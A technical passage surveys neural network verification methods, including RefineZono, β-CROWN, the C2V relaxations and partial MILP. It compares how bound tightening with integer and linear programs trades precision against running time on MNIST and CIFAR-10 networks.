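Jordan and colleagues tested the effect in ZonoDual, a verifier that bounds the output by splitting the network into many two-layer problems. On one MNIST network, adding boxes (limits on individual neurons) from a second method raised the lower bound after the first phase from −16.52 to −13.02, but increased the running time from 6 to 11 seconds. By the last phase, the version with the boxes had reached a better bound in less time (−4.47 after 107 seconds, compared with −5.63 after 169). The later phases solve integer programs, and Jordan and colleagues note that such limits often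 make these faster to solve.

Another option is to add the extra information to the zonotope as an inequality between noise symbols. For x₈ it would be −0.25 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃ ≥ −1. Researchers still use such constrained zonotopes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as tighter than ordinary zonotopes but more computationally demanding, since finding a bound requires solving an LP instead of just summing absolute values.

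### How RefineZono rations the solver

Refining every neuron's bounds with MILP would be far too slow, so RefineZono divides the layers into three groups. It uses MILP for the first group and LP with the triangle relaxation for the second. It doesn't run the solver on the last group, whose bounds improve only through the tighter bounds of earlier layers. The user chooses the size of each group. As in MIPVerify, the first layer never needs the solver.

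This order makes sense because a MILP for an early layer contains few ReLUs, so it is relatively fast to solve. A tighter bound there also reduces the error in all later layers, whereas a tighter bound near the output can improve only the few layers that remain.

Within a layer, RefineZono skips the neurons that DeepZ has shown to be inactive and ranks the rest twice, once by interval width and once by the total absolute weight of their connections to the next layer, with the largest first in both rankings. It adds the two ranks and starts with the smallest sums, which belong to neurons that are both uncertain and influential. Unlike MIPVerify, which stops tightening a neuron's bounds once its phase is known, RefineZono also considers neurons already known to be active. These neurons pass their values on unchanged, so tighter bounds on them can still help later layers.

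RefineZono limits the solver to T seconds per problem for a first batch of neurons. For a second batch, the limit is β times the average time the first batch took. If a call runs out of time, RefineZono keeps the best bound proved so far, as MIPVerify does.

For the fully connected MNIST networks, T was 1 second and β was 0.5. Layers 2 to 4 used MILP and later layers used LP. The first batch contained all the candidates in layer 2, a fifth of those in layer 3 and a twenty-fifth of those in layer 4. The second batch contained the rest. In convolutional networks, the convolutional layers had too many candidates, so Singh and colleagues refined only the fully connected layers, with limits of 10 or 15 seconds.

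The RefineZono paper tested the ranking by reversing it on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, so that the neurons ranked least important came first. The running time hardly changed, and the verifier failed on two images that it had proved robust with the original order. This is weak evidence for the ranking, but a large effect was unlikely because every candidate gets some solver time in either order, and the ranking only decides which neurons get the longer time limit. Later systems choose neurons with scores that depend more closely on the property to be proved.

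### Three suppliers for the same integer program

RefineZono can also run as a complete verifier. It first runs DeepZ on the whole network, and if that fails to prove the property, it encodes the full verification problem as a MILP using DeepZ's bounds. Because of this fallback, Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, discuss RefineZono among the complete methods.

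In this mode, Singh and colleagues could change the method that supplied the bounds while keeping the MILP solver that received them fixed. They tested three versions on an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, with ε set to 0.03. At that ε, DeepZ alone proved fewer than 40% of the images robust. Each version ran the MILP solver only on images that the supplying method had failed to settle. All three versions proved the same 85% of the images robust and differed only in running time.

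| Source of the bounds | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 28 s |
| LP | 35 s |
| Interval arithmetic | 123 s |

Interval bounds take almost no time to compute, so nearly all of the 123 seconds must have gone to the integer program. Using the tighter zonotope or LP bounds instead cuts the total by about three quarters. The choice between zonotopes and LP matters much less here, with a difference of only 7 seconds on one small network. Since the paper gives only total times, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from faster bound computation. Tjeng and colleagues had cut their build time by more than half by trying interval arithmetic before LP, and a similar saving here might have eliminated the difference.

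Zonotopes have a clearer advantage on larger networks. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, interval bounds were too loose to be useful, and computing LP bounds for all neurons took more than 20 minutes before the MILP solver could start. RefineZono's incomplete mode finished its whole analysis in 14 minutes on average.

Complete verification also worked on a difficult ACAS Xu property. The network has only five inputs, so Singh and colleagues split the input region into 6,300 smaller regions and verified them all in 227 seconds. That was more than four times as fast as Neurify, previously the fastest verifier for these networks.

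### What refinement gains and what it costs

For larger networks, Singh and colleagues ran RefineZono as an incomplete verifier and compared it with DeepZ and DeepPoly. For each network, they took the first 100 test images and left out those the network misclassified. The table gives the share of the remaining images that each method proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. A name such as 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons.

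| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, robust training | 0.07 | 38% (0.6 s) | 53% (0.3 s) | 53% (381 s) |
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.02 | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.02 | 28% (1.0 s) | 44% (0.3 s) | 59% (246 s) |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 13% (1.8 s) | 32% (0.5 s) | 39% (567 s) |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
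| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7% (1.4 s) | 13% (6.0 s) | 21% (748 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig, robust training | 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |
| MNIST ConvSuper, robust training | 0.1 | 97% (133 s) | 97% (400 s) | 97% (665 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 0.0012 | 31% (4.0 s) | 46% (0.6 s) | 46% (765 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, robust training | 0.03 | 17% (5.8 s) | 21% (20 s) | 21% (550 s) |

The best result is on the 6×100 MNIST network, where refinement more than doubled DeepZ's share and beat DeepPoly by 20 percentage points. On the wider 200-neuron networks, the lead over DeepPoly shrank to 7 or 8 points and the average time rose to between 9 and 14 minutes.

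On four of the ten networks, RefineZono proved no more than DeepPoly did. On the 5×100 network, both reached 53%, but RefineZono took more than a thousand times as long. The solver improved on the 38% that DeepZ reached alone, but DeepPoly achieved the same 15-point gain by choosing better lines for each ReLU, at 0.3 seconds per image. On ConvSuper, DeepZ had already proved nearly everything at the chosen ε, and larger values made its own analysis too slow.

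Training affects RefineZono's results more than network size does. Of the four networks with robust training, only ConvBig improves on DeepPoly, by two points. Such networks have fewer candidates for refinement, which also makes them faster to process. ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons as the MNIST ConvSmall network but took about a quarter of the time, even with a larger ε.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, an overlapping group, ran a similar comparison in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, with 1,000 images per network and a larger ε on three of the MNIST networks. RefineZono still beat DeepPoly on all five networks with ordinary training, but on the four with robust training it tied once and lost three times. The largest loss was on a big CIFAR-10 network, where RefineZono verified 305 images in 592 seconds each and DeepPoly verified 421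 in 43 seconds each. A weaker analysis with refinement can therefore do worse than a stronger analysis without it.

One remedy is to refine the stronger analysis, DeepPoly, whose lines also depend on l and u. The RefineZono paper had already suggested giving DeepPoly the solver's bounds. The 1,000-image study did this in a verifier called kPoly, which verified more images than RefineZono on all nine networks. But kPoly also relaxes several ReLUs jointly, so the switch to DeepPoly explains only part of the improvement.

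### A tighter relaxation in place of integer programs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) also gets past the convex relaxation barrier, but without treating phases as yes-or-no variables in an integer program. Its relaxation is tighter than the triangle and still handles one neuron at a time. The triangle uses only the bounds l and u on the ReLU's input x, although x is a weighted sum whose terms each have their own bounds.

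For the neuron y = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a and b each in [0, 1], the value before the ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper edge is y ≤ (a + b)/2. At a = 1 and b = 0, the real output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. The tighter relaxation replaces this edge with y ≤ a and y ≤ b, which forces y to be 0 at that point. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but a verifier doesn't need to list them. Given a point that the current relaxation allows, it can find a violated inequality, if there is one, in time proportional to the number of inputs.

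Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this relaxation. FastC2V starts with DeepPoly's lines, finds the point where they give the worst bound, and replaces upper lines with inequalities that exclude that point. For each neuron bound, OptC2V adds violated inequalities to an LP in three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified. The RefineZono figures come from the kPoly study.

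| Network | ε | DeepPoly | RefineZono | FastC2V | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 312 | 279 | 429 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 304 | 269 | 384 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 341 | 477 | 601 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 316 | 392 | 528 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162 | 179 | 274 | 436 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 652 | 648 | 691 | 771 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 | 347 | 390 | 398 |

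OptC2V verified more images than RefineZono on all seven networks. FastC2V verified more than RefineZono on five, all but the two with 100 neurons per layer. On each of those five, FastC2V averaged less than a minute per image, while RefineZono's averages ranged from about 5 to 14 minutes. The times come from different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. OptC2V is much slower than FastC2V and took almost an hour per image on the 9×200 network.

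Some of FastC2V's lead comes from its starting point rather than its new inequalities, since plain DeepPoly already verified slightly more images than RefineZono on the last two networks in the table. The ConvBig result is also uncertain because Tjandraatmadja and colleagues verified 652 images there with their own version of DeepPoly, while the kPoly study reported 711, a difference larger than FastC2V's lead of 43. The strongest evidence for FastC2V comes from the two 200-neuron networks and the MNIST ConvSmall network, where it verified 76 to 136 more images than RefineZono.

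These results suggest that much of RefineZono's solver time was spent compensating for its loose ReLU relaxation. Integer programs still gave it an advantage over FastC2V on narrow networks, where each program has fewer unstable neurons to handle. On wider networks, applying a better relaxation to every neuron achieved more than short solver calls did, and took far less time.

That is a reason to change which methods exchange bounds, but the argument for exchanging them still holds. The tighter relaxation needs bounds on each neuron's inputs, which any sound method can provide. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues propose a hybrid similar to RefineZono that uses OptC2V in the early layers, where precision has the most effect, and FastC2V in the rest.

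Faster bounding methods also made it practical to search over many cases. Jordan and colleagues list β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, as verifying 69.9% of images at ε = 0.026, in 102 seconds per image. The network appears to be the 6×100 one on which RefineZono verified less than a third of the images.

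## β-CROWN: branch and bound that starts from another method's bounds

β-CROWN spends most of its time on branch and bound, unlike RefineZono, which spends most of its time tightening neuron bounds before it checks the property. On a GPU, β-CROWN can work through hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. Each case still depends on bounds for the hidden neurons, which β-CROWN can compute itself or take from a slower, more precise method.

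### How β-CROWN bounds one case

Fixing a neuron's phase makes its ReLU linear and restricts the case to inputs that put the neuron in that phase. CROWN can use the linearity but not the restriction, because its last step optimises a linear expression over the whole input box. An LP solver can use both, but it is slow and hard to run on a GPU.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the restriction to bound propagation by means of a multiplier β. Take the neuron p = x₁ + x₂ from the small network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose that the same layer has another neuron, t = 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole box, t can reach 3. In the case where p is inactive, p ≤ 0, so −β·p is never negative for β ≥ 0, and therefore

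t ≤ t − β·p = (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

With β = 0 this gives 3, the same as CROWN. With β = 0.5 it gives 2, and with β = 1 it gives 1, which is the true maximum here. In a deeper network, the method adds one such term for every split neuron as it substitutes backwards through the layers. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the search for β can stop early, as it can for α. Wang and colleagues run 20 steps of gradient ascent on the multipliers β and the slopes α together.

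For fixed neuron bounds, the best α and β provably give exactly the bound that an LP solver would find with the same splits. The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory cases. If p and q = x₁ − x₂ are both inactive, x₁ can't be positive, so no input satisfies a case that also requires a neuron with the value x₁ − 0.5 to be active. The bound for such a case grows without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can drop it. Plain CROWN can't detect these contradictions, so a branch-and-bound verifier built on it needs an LP solver to be complete.

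β-CROWN is much faster than BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that uses an LP solver. On a CIFAR-10 network called Base, β-CROWN averaged 208,000 cases in 118 seconds per problem, while BaBSR averaged about 1,000 cases in 2,368 seconds. The two ran on different hardware, but β-CROWN's GPU explains only part of the difference, since β-CROWN needed 249 seconds on a single CPU core.

### Bounds computed once or after every split

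Like CROWN, β-CROWN needs the bounds l and u for every ReLU that is still unstable in a case. Splitting one neuron can tighten the bounds on every neuron in later layers, but Wang and colleagues found that recomputing them after each split was too slow for the networks they tested. They compute the hidden bounds once, at the root of the search, and afterwards update only the bounds of the neuron they split. The root bounds remain sound because each case covers part of the original region, but they are looser than recomputed bounds would be.

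De Palma, Bunel and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). They changed only the source of the hidden bounds, keeping the same branching rule and method for bounding the output. One version used the better of the bounds from interval arithmetic and WK, a form of bound propagation by Wong and Kolter that bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Another used the better of the bounds from WK and CROWN. Both recomputed the hidden bounds after every split, while a third version used WK and CROWN only at the root.

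The test set had 100 robustness problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs. The table gives the average time and number of cases per problem, with a time limit of one hour.

| Hidden bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and WK, every split | 527 s, 94,959 cases | 246 s, 21,429 cases | 31.5 s, 1,704 cases |
| WK and CROWN, every split | 385 s, 56,824 cases | 248 s, 15,750 cases | 18.0 s, 490 cases |
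| WK and CROWN, root only | 329 s, 97,219 cases | 230 s, 43,953 cases | 11.4 s, 534 cases |

Replacing intervals with CROWN reduced the number of cases on all three networks. De Palma and colleagues write that it also reduced the time on all three, but their figures show a slight increase on Wide, where computing the tighter bounds took about as much time as they saved.

Computing the bounds only at the root increased the number of cases everywhere but still gave the lowest times, because each case took less work. Bounding the output takes one computation, while updating the hidden bounds after an early split can take two for every neuron in the later layers, or thousands in a medium-sized convolutional network. On Deep, a case took about 37 milliseconds with updates and 21 without. The updates saved only 44 cases out of 534, far too few to make up for the extra time.

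The averages for Base and Wide understate the benefit. On Base, seven problems timed out with either version of WK and CROWN. Each counts as a full hour, adding 252 seconds to both averages. Excluding those problems, the average is about 143 seconds with updates and 83 seconds without updates. On Wide, the same calculation gives 34 and 15 seconds. Timeouts also inflate the case counts, since a faster verifier gets through more cases before the hour ends.

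Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the verifier recomputed bounds after every split, a new branching rule reduced the average number of cases on Deep from 15,443 to 13,573 but increased the time from 234 to 256 seconds. The rule tended to split neurons in earlier layers, which left more hidden bounds to update.

### Refined β-CROWN

Every case reuses the root bounds, so spending much more time on them than on any later bound can be worthwhile. Refined β-CROWN spends that time tightening them with MILP. For four small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing hidden-neuron bounds with Gurobi on 16 CPU threads, then ran branch and bound from those bounds on a GPU.

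The 69.9% result for β-CROWN at the end of the previous section came from this method, on the network listed here as 5×100. On the other three networks, it verified 62.0% (8×100), 77.4% (5×200) and 73.5% (8×200) of 1,000 images, in about 90 to 100 seconds per image. PRIMA, the strongest incomplete verifier in the comparison, relaxes several ReLUs jointly but doesn't branch. It verified between 42.8% and 69.0% of the images and took longer on every network.

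These results don't show how much the MILP step contributed, because Wang and colleagues didn't publish results for the same networks without it. They say only that the tighter bounds were "quite helpful". Liao and colleagues later made the comparison on 100 images per network. The table gives the share of images that each version could neither verify nor refute, with the average time in brackets.

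| Network | ReLUs | Without MILP bounds, 30 s limit | Without MILP bounds, 2,000 s limit | With MILP bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 500 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) |
| 5×200 | 1,000 | 47% (17 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) |
| 8×100 | 800 | 58% (20 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) |
| 8×200 | 1,600 | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) |

Raising the unrefined version's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled at most another 5% of the images. Using MILP bounds instead settled another 37 or 38% on every network, in about a tenth of the time that the unrefined version took with the longer limit. A longer run lets the verifier process proportionally more cases, but each additional neuron to split can double the number of cases. MILP bounds leave fewer neurons to split, and they aren't subject to the convex relaxation barrier, which still limits β-CROWN's bound on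 each case.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the unrefined version, which had a GPU but not the extra CPU threads that ran Gurobi. The extra threads are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the unrefined version gained little from a time limit more than sixty times as long.

The α,β-CROWN team used the same approach in that year's contest. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), their entry computed MILP bounds for as many neurons as the time limit allowed and used α-CROWN for the rest. It skipped LP bounds, which MIPVerify relies on, because α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than an ordinary LP when it also optimises the bounds on hidden neurons.

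### One LP verifier with three suppliers

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the source of the hidden bounds affects an LP verifier that doesn't branch. They gave it bounds from WK, CROWN and jointly optimised CROWN, which adjusts the slopes behind the hidden bounds together with those for the output. The table shows the share of 200 images verified on each of seven networks, with the average time in brackets. The last column gives the result of jointly optimised CROWN on its own.

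| Network | LP with WK bounds | LP with CROWN bounds | LP with jointly optimised bounds | Jointly optimised CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0.5% (16 s) | 3.5% (22 s) | 14.0% (40 s) | 14.0% (2.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 14.5% (612 s) | 21.5% (941 s) | 21.5% (977 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 41.0% (1,361 s) | 45.0% (1,570 s) | 45.0% (1,451 s) | 45.0% (4.0 s) |
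| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 35.0% (114 s) | 36.0% (123 s) | 36.0% (122 s) | 36.0% (2.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% (140 s) | 41.5% (147 s) | 42.0% (152 s) | 42.0% (1.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 19.0% (84 s) | 24.0% (119 s) | 25.0% (95 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 36.5% (117 s) | 38.5% (126 s) | 38.5% (127 s) | 38.5% (2.0 s) |

Better bounds never reduced the share verified, and on the MNIST network they raised it from 0.5% to 14%. On the CIFAR-10 networks, most of the improvement came from replacing WK with CROWN, and joint optimisation added at most one percentage point.

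But the last two columns show that, on all seven networks, the LP verifier with the jointly optimised bounds verified the same percentage of images as the method that supplied them, and it took between 15 and 360 times as long. The equivalence with LP would lead us to expect this, because if the first method has already found nearly the best slopes, an LP built on the same bounds can improve almost nothing. So passing bounds to a second method helps only if that method can use them in a way the first can't.

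With branch and bound, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of the images on the MNIST network in 21 seconds and 46.5% on CNN-B-Adv in 32 seconds. The β multipliers account for part of this, since the same program verified 66.0% and 38.5% with β switched off.

Joint optimisation also takes time and may not be worth it on an easy network. In Wang and colleagues' branch-and-bound tests, it cut the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 on Wide, but raised it from 5.2 to 5.7 on Deep, where looser bounds were good enough.

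### When a tighter bound gives a worse result

In all these experiments, a tighter bound could waste time but did not cause the LP verifier to prove less. Plain CROWN, however, can prove less when given a tighter bound. CROWN gives the lower line for an unstable ReLU slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise. This choice gives the relaxation with the smaller area, but it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the ReLU's output.

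Suppose that a neuron's value x ranges from −1 to 0.9 and that the network then computes ReLU(x) − x. The true minimum is 0. Suppose also that the first supplier gives the sound but loose bounds [−1, 1.1]. Since 1.1 ≥ 1, CROWN picks slope 1 and gets

ReLU(x) − x ≥ x − x = 0.

A better supplier now gives the exact bounds [−1, 0.9]. Since 0.9 < 1, CROWN switches to slope 0 and gets

ReLU(x) − x ≥ 0 − x ≥ −0.9.

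The neuron bound has improved, but the lower bound on the output has fallen from 0 to −0.9. If the property were ReLU(x) − x ≥ −0.5, CROWN would prove it with the loose neuron bounds and fail with the tight ones. Both output bounds are sound, so a check for unsound bounds would not detect the problem.

The triangle relaxation avoids this problem because it keeps both lower edges, so an LP gets 0 with either pair of bounds. More generally, tightening l or u produces a triangle that lies inside the old one, so the LP's result can't get worse. CROWN's two relaxations aren't nested, because changing the slope excludes some points and adds others. RefineZono's looser bound on x₁₁ had a similar cause, a change in the slope of the zonotope band.

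Optimising the slope, as α-CROWN does, fixes the problem in this example. For a slope α, the output bound is −0.9·(1 − α), which rises to 0 as α approaches 1. With the optimiser and step sizes that Wang and colleagues used, a search starting at slope 0 would reach slope 1 in about 12 of its 20 steps. Taking the better of CROWN and WK, as De Palma and colleagues do for hidden bounds, would partly fix the problem, because WK's slope of about 0.47 gives an output bound of about −0.47. A verifier that has stored the bound from before the update can also use whichever of the old and new bounds is better.

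### The CNN-B-Adv comparison

MILP refinement worked well on networks with up to 1,600 ReLUs, but CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, has 16,634. On this network, Liao and colleagues report that refined β-CROWN verified 27% of the images in 361 seconds each, while ordinary β-CROWN verified 46.5% in 32 seconds each. Taken at face value, these figures mean that refinement made the verifier slower and much less effective.

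The 27% figure is mislabeled. Liao and colleagues took it from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which reports it for α-CROWN+MIP, a combination that passes bounds in the opposite direction. α-CROWN computes the hidden bounds and passes them to Gurobi, which then tries to solve the whole problem as a MILP within 600 seconds. The 46.5% for β-CROWN is correct and matches Wang and colleagues' original table. In their own experiments, Liao and colleagues give no result for refined β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv and say it can't scale to a network that size.

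That explanation is plausible even without the 27% figure. Wang and colleagues write that MILP bounds don't scale beyond very small fully connected networks. The second layer of CNN-B-Adv alone has 8,192 neurons, so computing a lower and an upper bound for each would require 16,384 integer programs. Even at one second per program, solving them on 16 threads would take 17 minutes per image. The 5×100 network has only 400 neurons after its first layer, so it would take 50 seconds at the same rate.

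The mislabelled result still shows how a MILP solver performs with α-CROWN's bounds. On CNN-B-Adv, this combination, α-CROWN+MIP, did far worse than branch and bound on a GPU. On three of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, however, it verified 2 to 2.5 percentage points more than β-CROWN, though it took 3 to 13 times as long. On the remaining three networks, it was slower and verified less.

The MILP solver needs far fewer cases than β-CROWN, but each takes much longer. On Base, it averaged 8,523 cases in 336 seconds, while β-CROWN averaged 208,018 in 118 seconds. *General Cutting Planes* attributes the low count to constraints that the solver derives before branching, some of which link neurons in several layers. That paper's verifier, GCP-CROWN, passes such constraints to bound propagation and reached 48.5% on CNN-B-Adv.

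Good hidden bounds help the MILP solver a great deal. De Palma and colleagues had also run Gurobi on Base, Wide and Deep, using the better of the interval and WK bounds, and it timed out on 57%, 38% and 25% of the problems. With α-CROWN's bounds, the timeout rates on the same problems were 3%, 0% and 0%. Both experiments allowed an hour per problem. The machines and solver settings differed, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain why almost all the timeouts disappeared.

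CNN-B-Adv remains difficult to verify. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), β-CROWN verified 47.5% of the images and a newer method that adds linear constraints verified 54.5%, while attacks showed that at most 65% could be robust. Liao and colleagues returned to integer programs for this network, but made each one small enough to solve by giving binary variables to only a few selected ReLUs.

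## Many small integer programs that tighten bounds layer by layer

Refined β-CROWN stops scaling because each of its integer programs has a binary variable for every unstable ReLU before the neuron it bounds. A verifier can make these programs smaller by keeping a few ReLUs exact and relaxing the rest to triangles, or by leaving out the earliest layers and keeping only intervals for their outputs. Both methods lose some precision on each neuron. To compensate, the verifier bounds the neurons of every layer in turn and uses each layer's bounds in the programs for the next layer.

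Optimisation researchers use the term optimisation-based bound tightening for any method that computes neuron bounds with a solver, including the LP and MILP methods in earlier sections. These methods also need initial bounds from another method, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* notes that their efficiency depends on the quality of the interval bounds they start from.

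The methods in this section spend most of their time tightening bounds on hidden neurons. As *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, most branch-and-bound verifiers, such as β-CROWN, instead fix those bounds at the start and focus on the last layer.

### Partial MILP

Liao and colleagues call their version partial MILP. It works as follows:

1. Start with the bounds on the inputs. Interval arithmetic turns these into exact bounds for the first layer.
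2. For each neuron in the next layer, choose the K earlier ReLUs that matter most to it.
3. Encode the network up to this neuron, with binary variables for the chosen ReLUs and triangles for the other unstable ones. Add all the bounds found so far.
4. Minimise and maximise the neuron's value with Gurobi, and store the results as its bounds.
5. Once the whole layer is finished, move on to the next.

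As in RefineZono, each program allows every real behaviour of the network, so its bounds are safe to use in later programs. The bounds of neurons in the same layer can be computed independently, so the solver can work on many of them at once.

For a network with N neurons, partial MILP solves about N·2ᴷ linear programs in the worst case, while branch and bound may have to consider 2ᴺ cases for each output. This comparison overstates the advantage of partial MILP, because branch and bound usually discards most of its cases early. Branch and bound also gives a definite answer when it finishes, whereas partial MILP may still return "unknown" after solving all its programs. On an easy problem, a few quick splits also take much less time than solving two integer programs for every neuron.

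What matters in practice is how much precision a small K gives up. Liao and colleagues measured this on the third layer of the 5×100 MNIST network, for one image:

| Exact ReLUs | Average width of the bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LP) | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 24 | 1.08 | 70.8 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373.1 |
| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

With 24 exact ReLUs, partial MILP gets 79% of the possible improvement over LP in about 2% of the full MILP's time. The time grows slowly up to about 20 exact ReLUs, probably because Gurobi's heuristics let it skip most combinations of phases. Beyond that, it climbs steeply. Liao and colleagues use 21 to 24 exact ReLUs for this layer.

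Partial MILP tightens bounds faster than keeping every ReLU exact and stopping the solver early, which also gives valid bounds. For a deep layer of an MNIST network, partial MILP with six exact ReLUs reached an average bound width of 2.80 in 21 seconds. The full MILP took 407 seconds to reach the same width, starting from the same bounds on the earlier layers.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether precise bounds on one layer help tighten the next. They bounded the third layer of the 5×100 network twice, once using LP bounds on the second layer and once using partial MILP bounds. The third-layer bounds were much tighter with the partial MILP bounds. This result is their main reason for running many small programs throughout the network instead of a few large ones at the output, but it comes from only one layer of one small network.

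### The solution-aware score

How well partial MILP works depends on which ReLUs are encoded exactly. *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of small programs with few binary variables. According to Liao and colleagues, its rule for choosing the exact ReLUs considered only the layer immediately before the target neuron and ranked each ReLU by the width of its bounds times the size of its weight.

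A ReLU can score high on width and weight without needing a binary variable. For example, suppose we want an upper bound on ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), where p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ are the neurons from the small network, both with bounds [−2, 2]. The rule gives both ReLUs a score of 4, but an LP finds the exact maximum, 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so neither needs a binary variable.

Liao and colleagues' solution-aware score therefore solves this LP first, with every unstable ReLU relaxed, and looks at what each ReLU does in the solution. For a ReLU b in the layer just before the target neuron z, the score is

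score(b) = w · (ŷ − ReLU(x̂)),

where w is the weight from b to z, x̂ is the value that the LP solution gives b before its ReLU, and ŷ is the output it gives b. The bracket measures how far the relaxation has departed from the real function. When the solver maximises z, a ReLU with a negative weight always scores zero, because the solver makes its output as small as possible, and the smallest output that the triangle allows is the real one.

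For a ReLU a that is two layers back, the method computes how much a's output would change if a were exact, and follows that change through each neuron b in between. If b has a positive weight to z, the LP has put b on the sloping upper edge of its triangle, so the change is multiplied by u/(u − l). If the weight is negative, b already behaves like a real ReLU, so the change passes through in full when b is positive and disappears when b is negative.

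The LP solution is essential here because it gives the sign of b. Liao and colleagues also adapted two rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose their splits. These rules are computed without an LP solution, so they apply the same factor whatever phase b is in and can badly overestimate or underestimate a ReLU's importance.

Liao and colleagues prove that making a single ReLU exact can't improve the bound on z by more than that ReLU's solution-aware score. If the score is zero, making that ReLU alone exact doesn't improve the bound.

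A ReLU that does not tighten a bound on its own may still do so together with others. In the small network, LP gives r = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) an upper bound of 3. Making either ReLU exact leaves the bound at 3, but making both exact lowers it to 2. The scores depend on which of the many LP solutions with r = 3 the solver returns. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs score 0.5, but with x₁ = x₂ = 1, p scores 0 and q scores 1. In the second case, a rule that skipped every ReLU with a zero score would skip p and leave the bound at 3. Partial MILP reduces this risk by always keeping a minimum number of ReLUs exact and applying a score threshold only to the last three.

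In practice, the solution-aware score needs far fewer binary variables than the other rules. Liao and colleagues compared them on one image for CNN-B-Adv, the convolutional network on which refined β-CROWN isn't feasible. To reach the same average width in the fourth layer, the solution-aware score needed 10 exact ReLUs, compared with 22 for the better of the other rules. At a looser width, it needed 4, compared with 24 for Huang and colleagues' rule. The running times differ less, since many of the irrelevant ReLUs that the branching rules pick add little work for the solver.

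The score is a bad guide to the order in which the solver should branch. With 45 exact ReLUs, Gurobi reached the same final bound in 252 seconds with its own order and 448 seconds when forced to follow the score. The score describes one LP solution, which stops being relevant as soon as the search moves to a different case.

### Hybrid MILP

Liao and colleagues' full verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds on the smaller networks and 30 seconds on the larger ones. It then runs Partial MILP on the images that α,β-CROWN has neither verified nor refuted.

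The paper describes α,β-CROWN passing undecided images to the partial MILP algorithm, which takes only the bounds on the input layer and computes everything else itself. Hybrid MILP therefore passes neuron bounds from the integer programs for one layer to those for the next, not from one verifier to the other. The bounds that α-CROWN computes before any splitting hold over the same region, so partial MILP could use them soundly and skip the programs for neurons that they already show to be stable. Liao and colleagues don't describe doing this.

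The table gives the share of the first 100 test images that each verifier left undecided, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
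| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | not feasible | 10% (402 s) |
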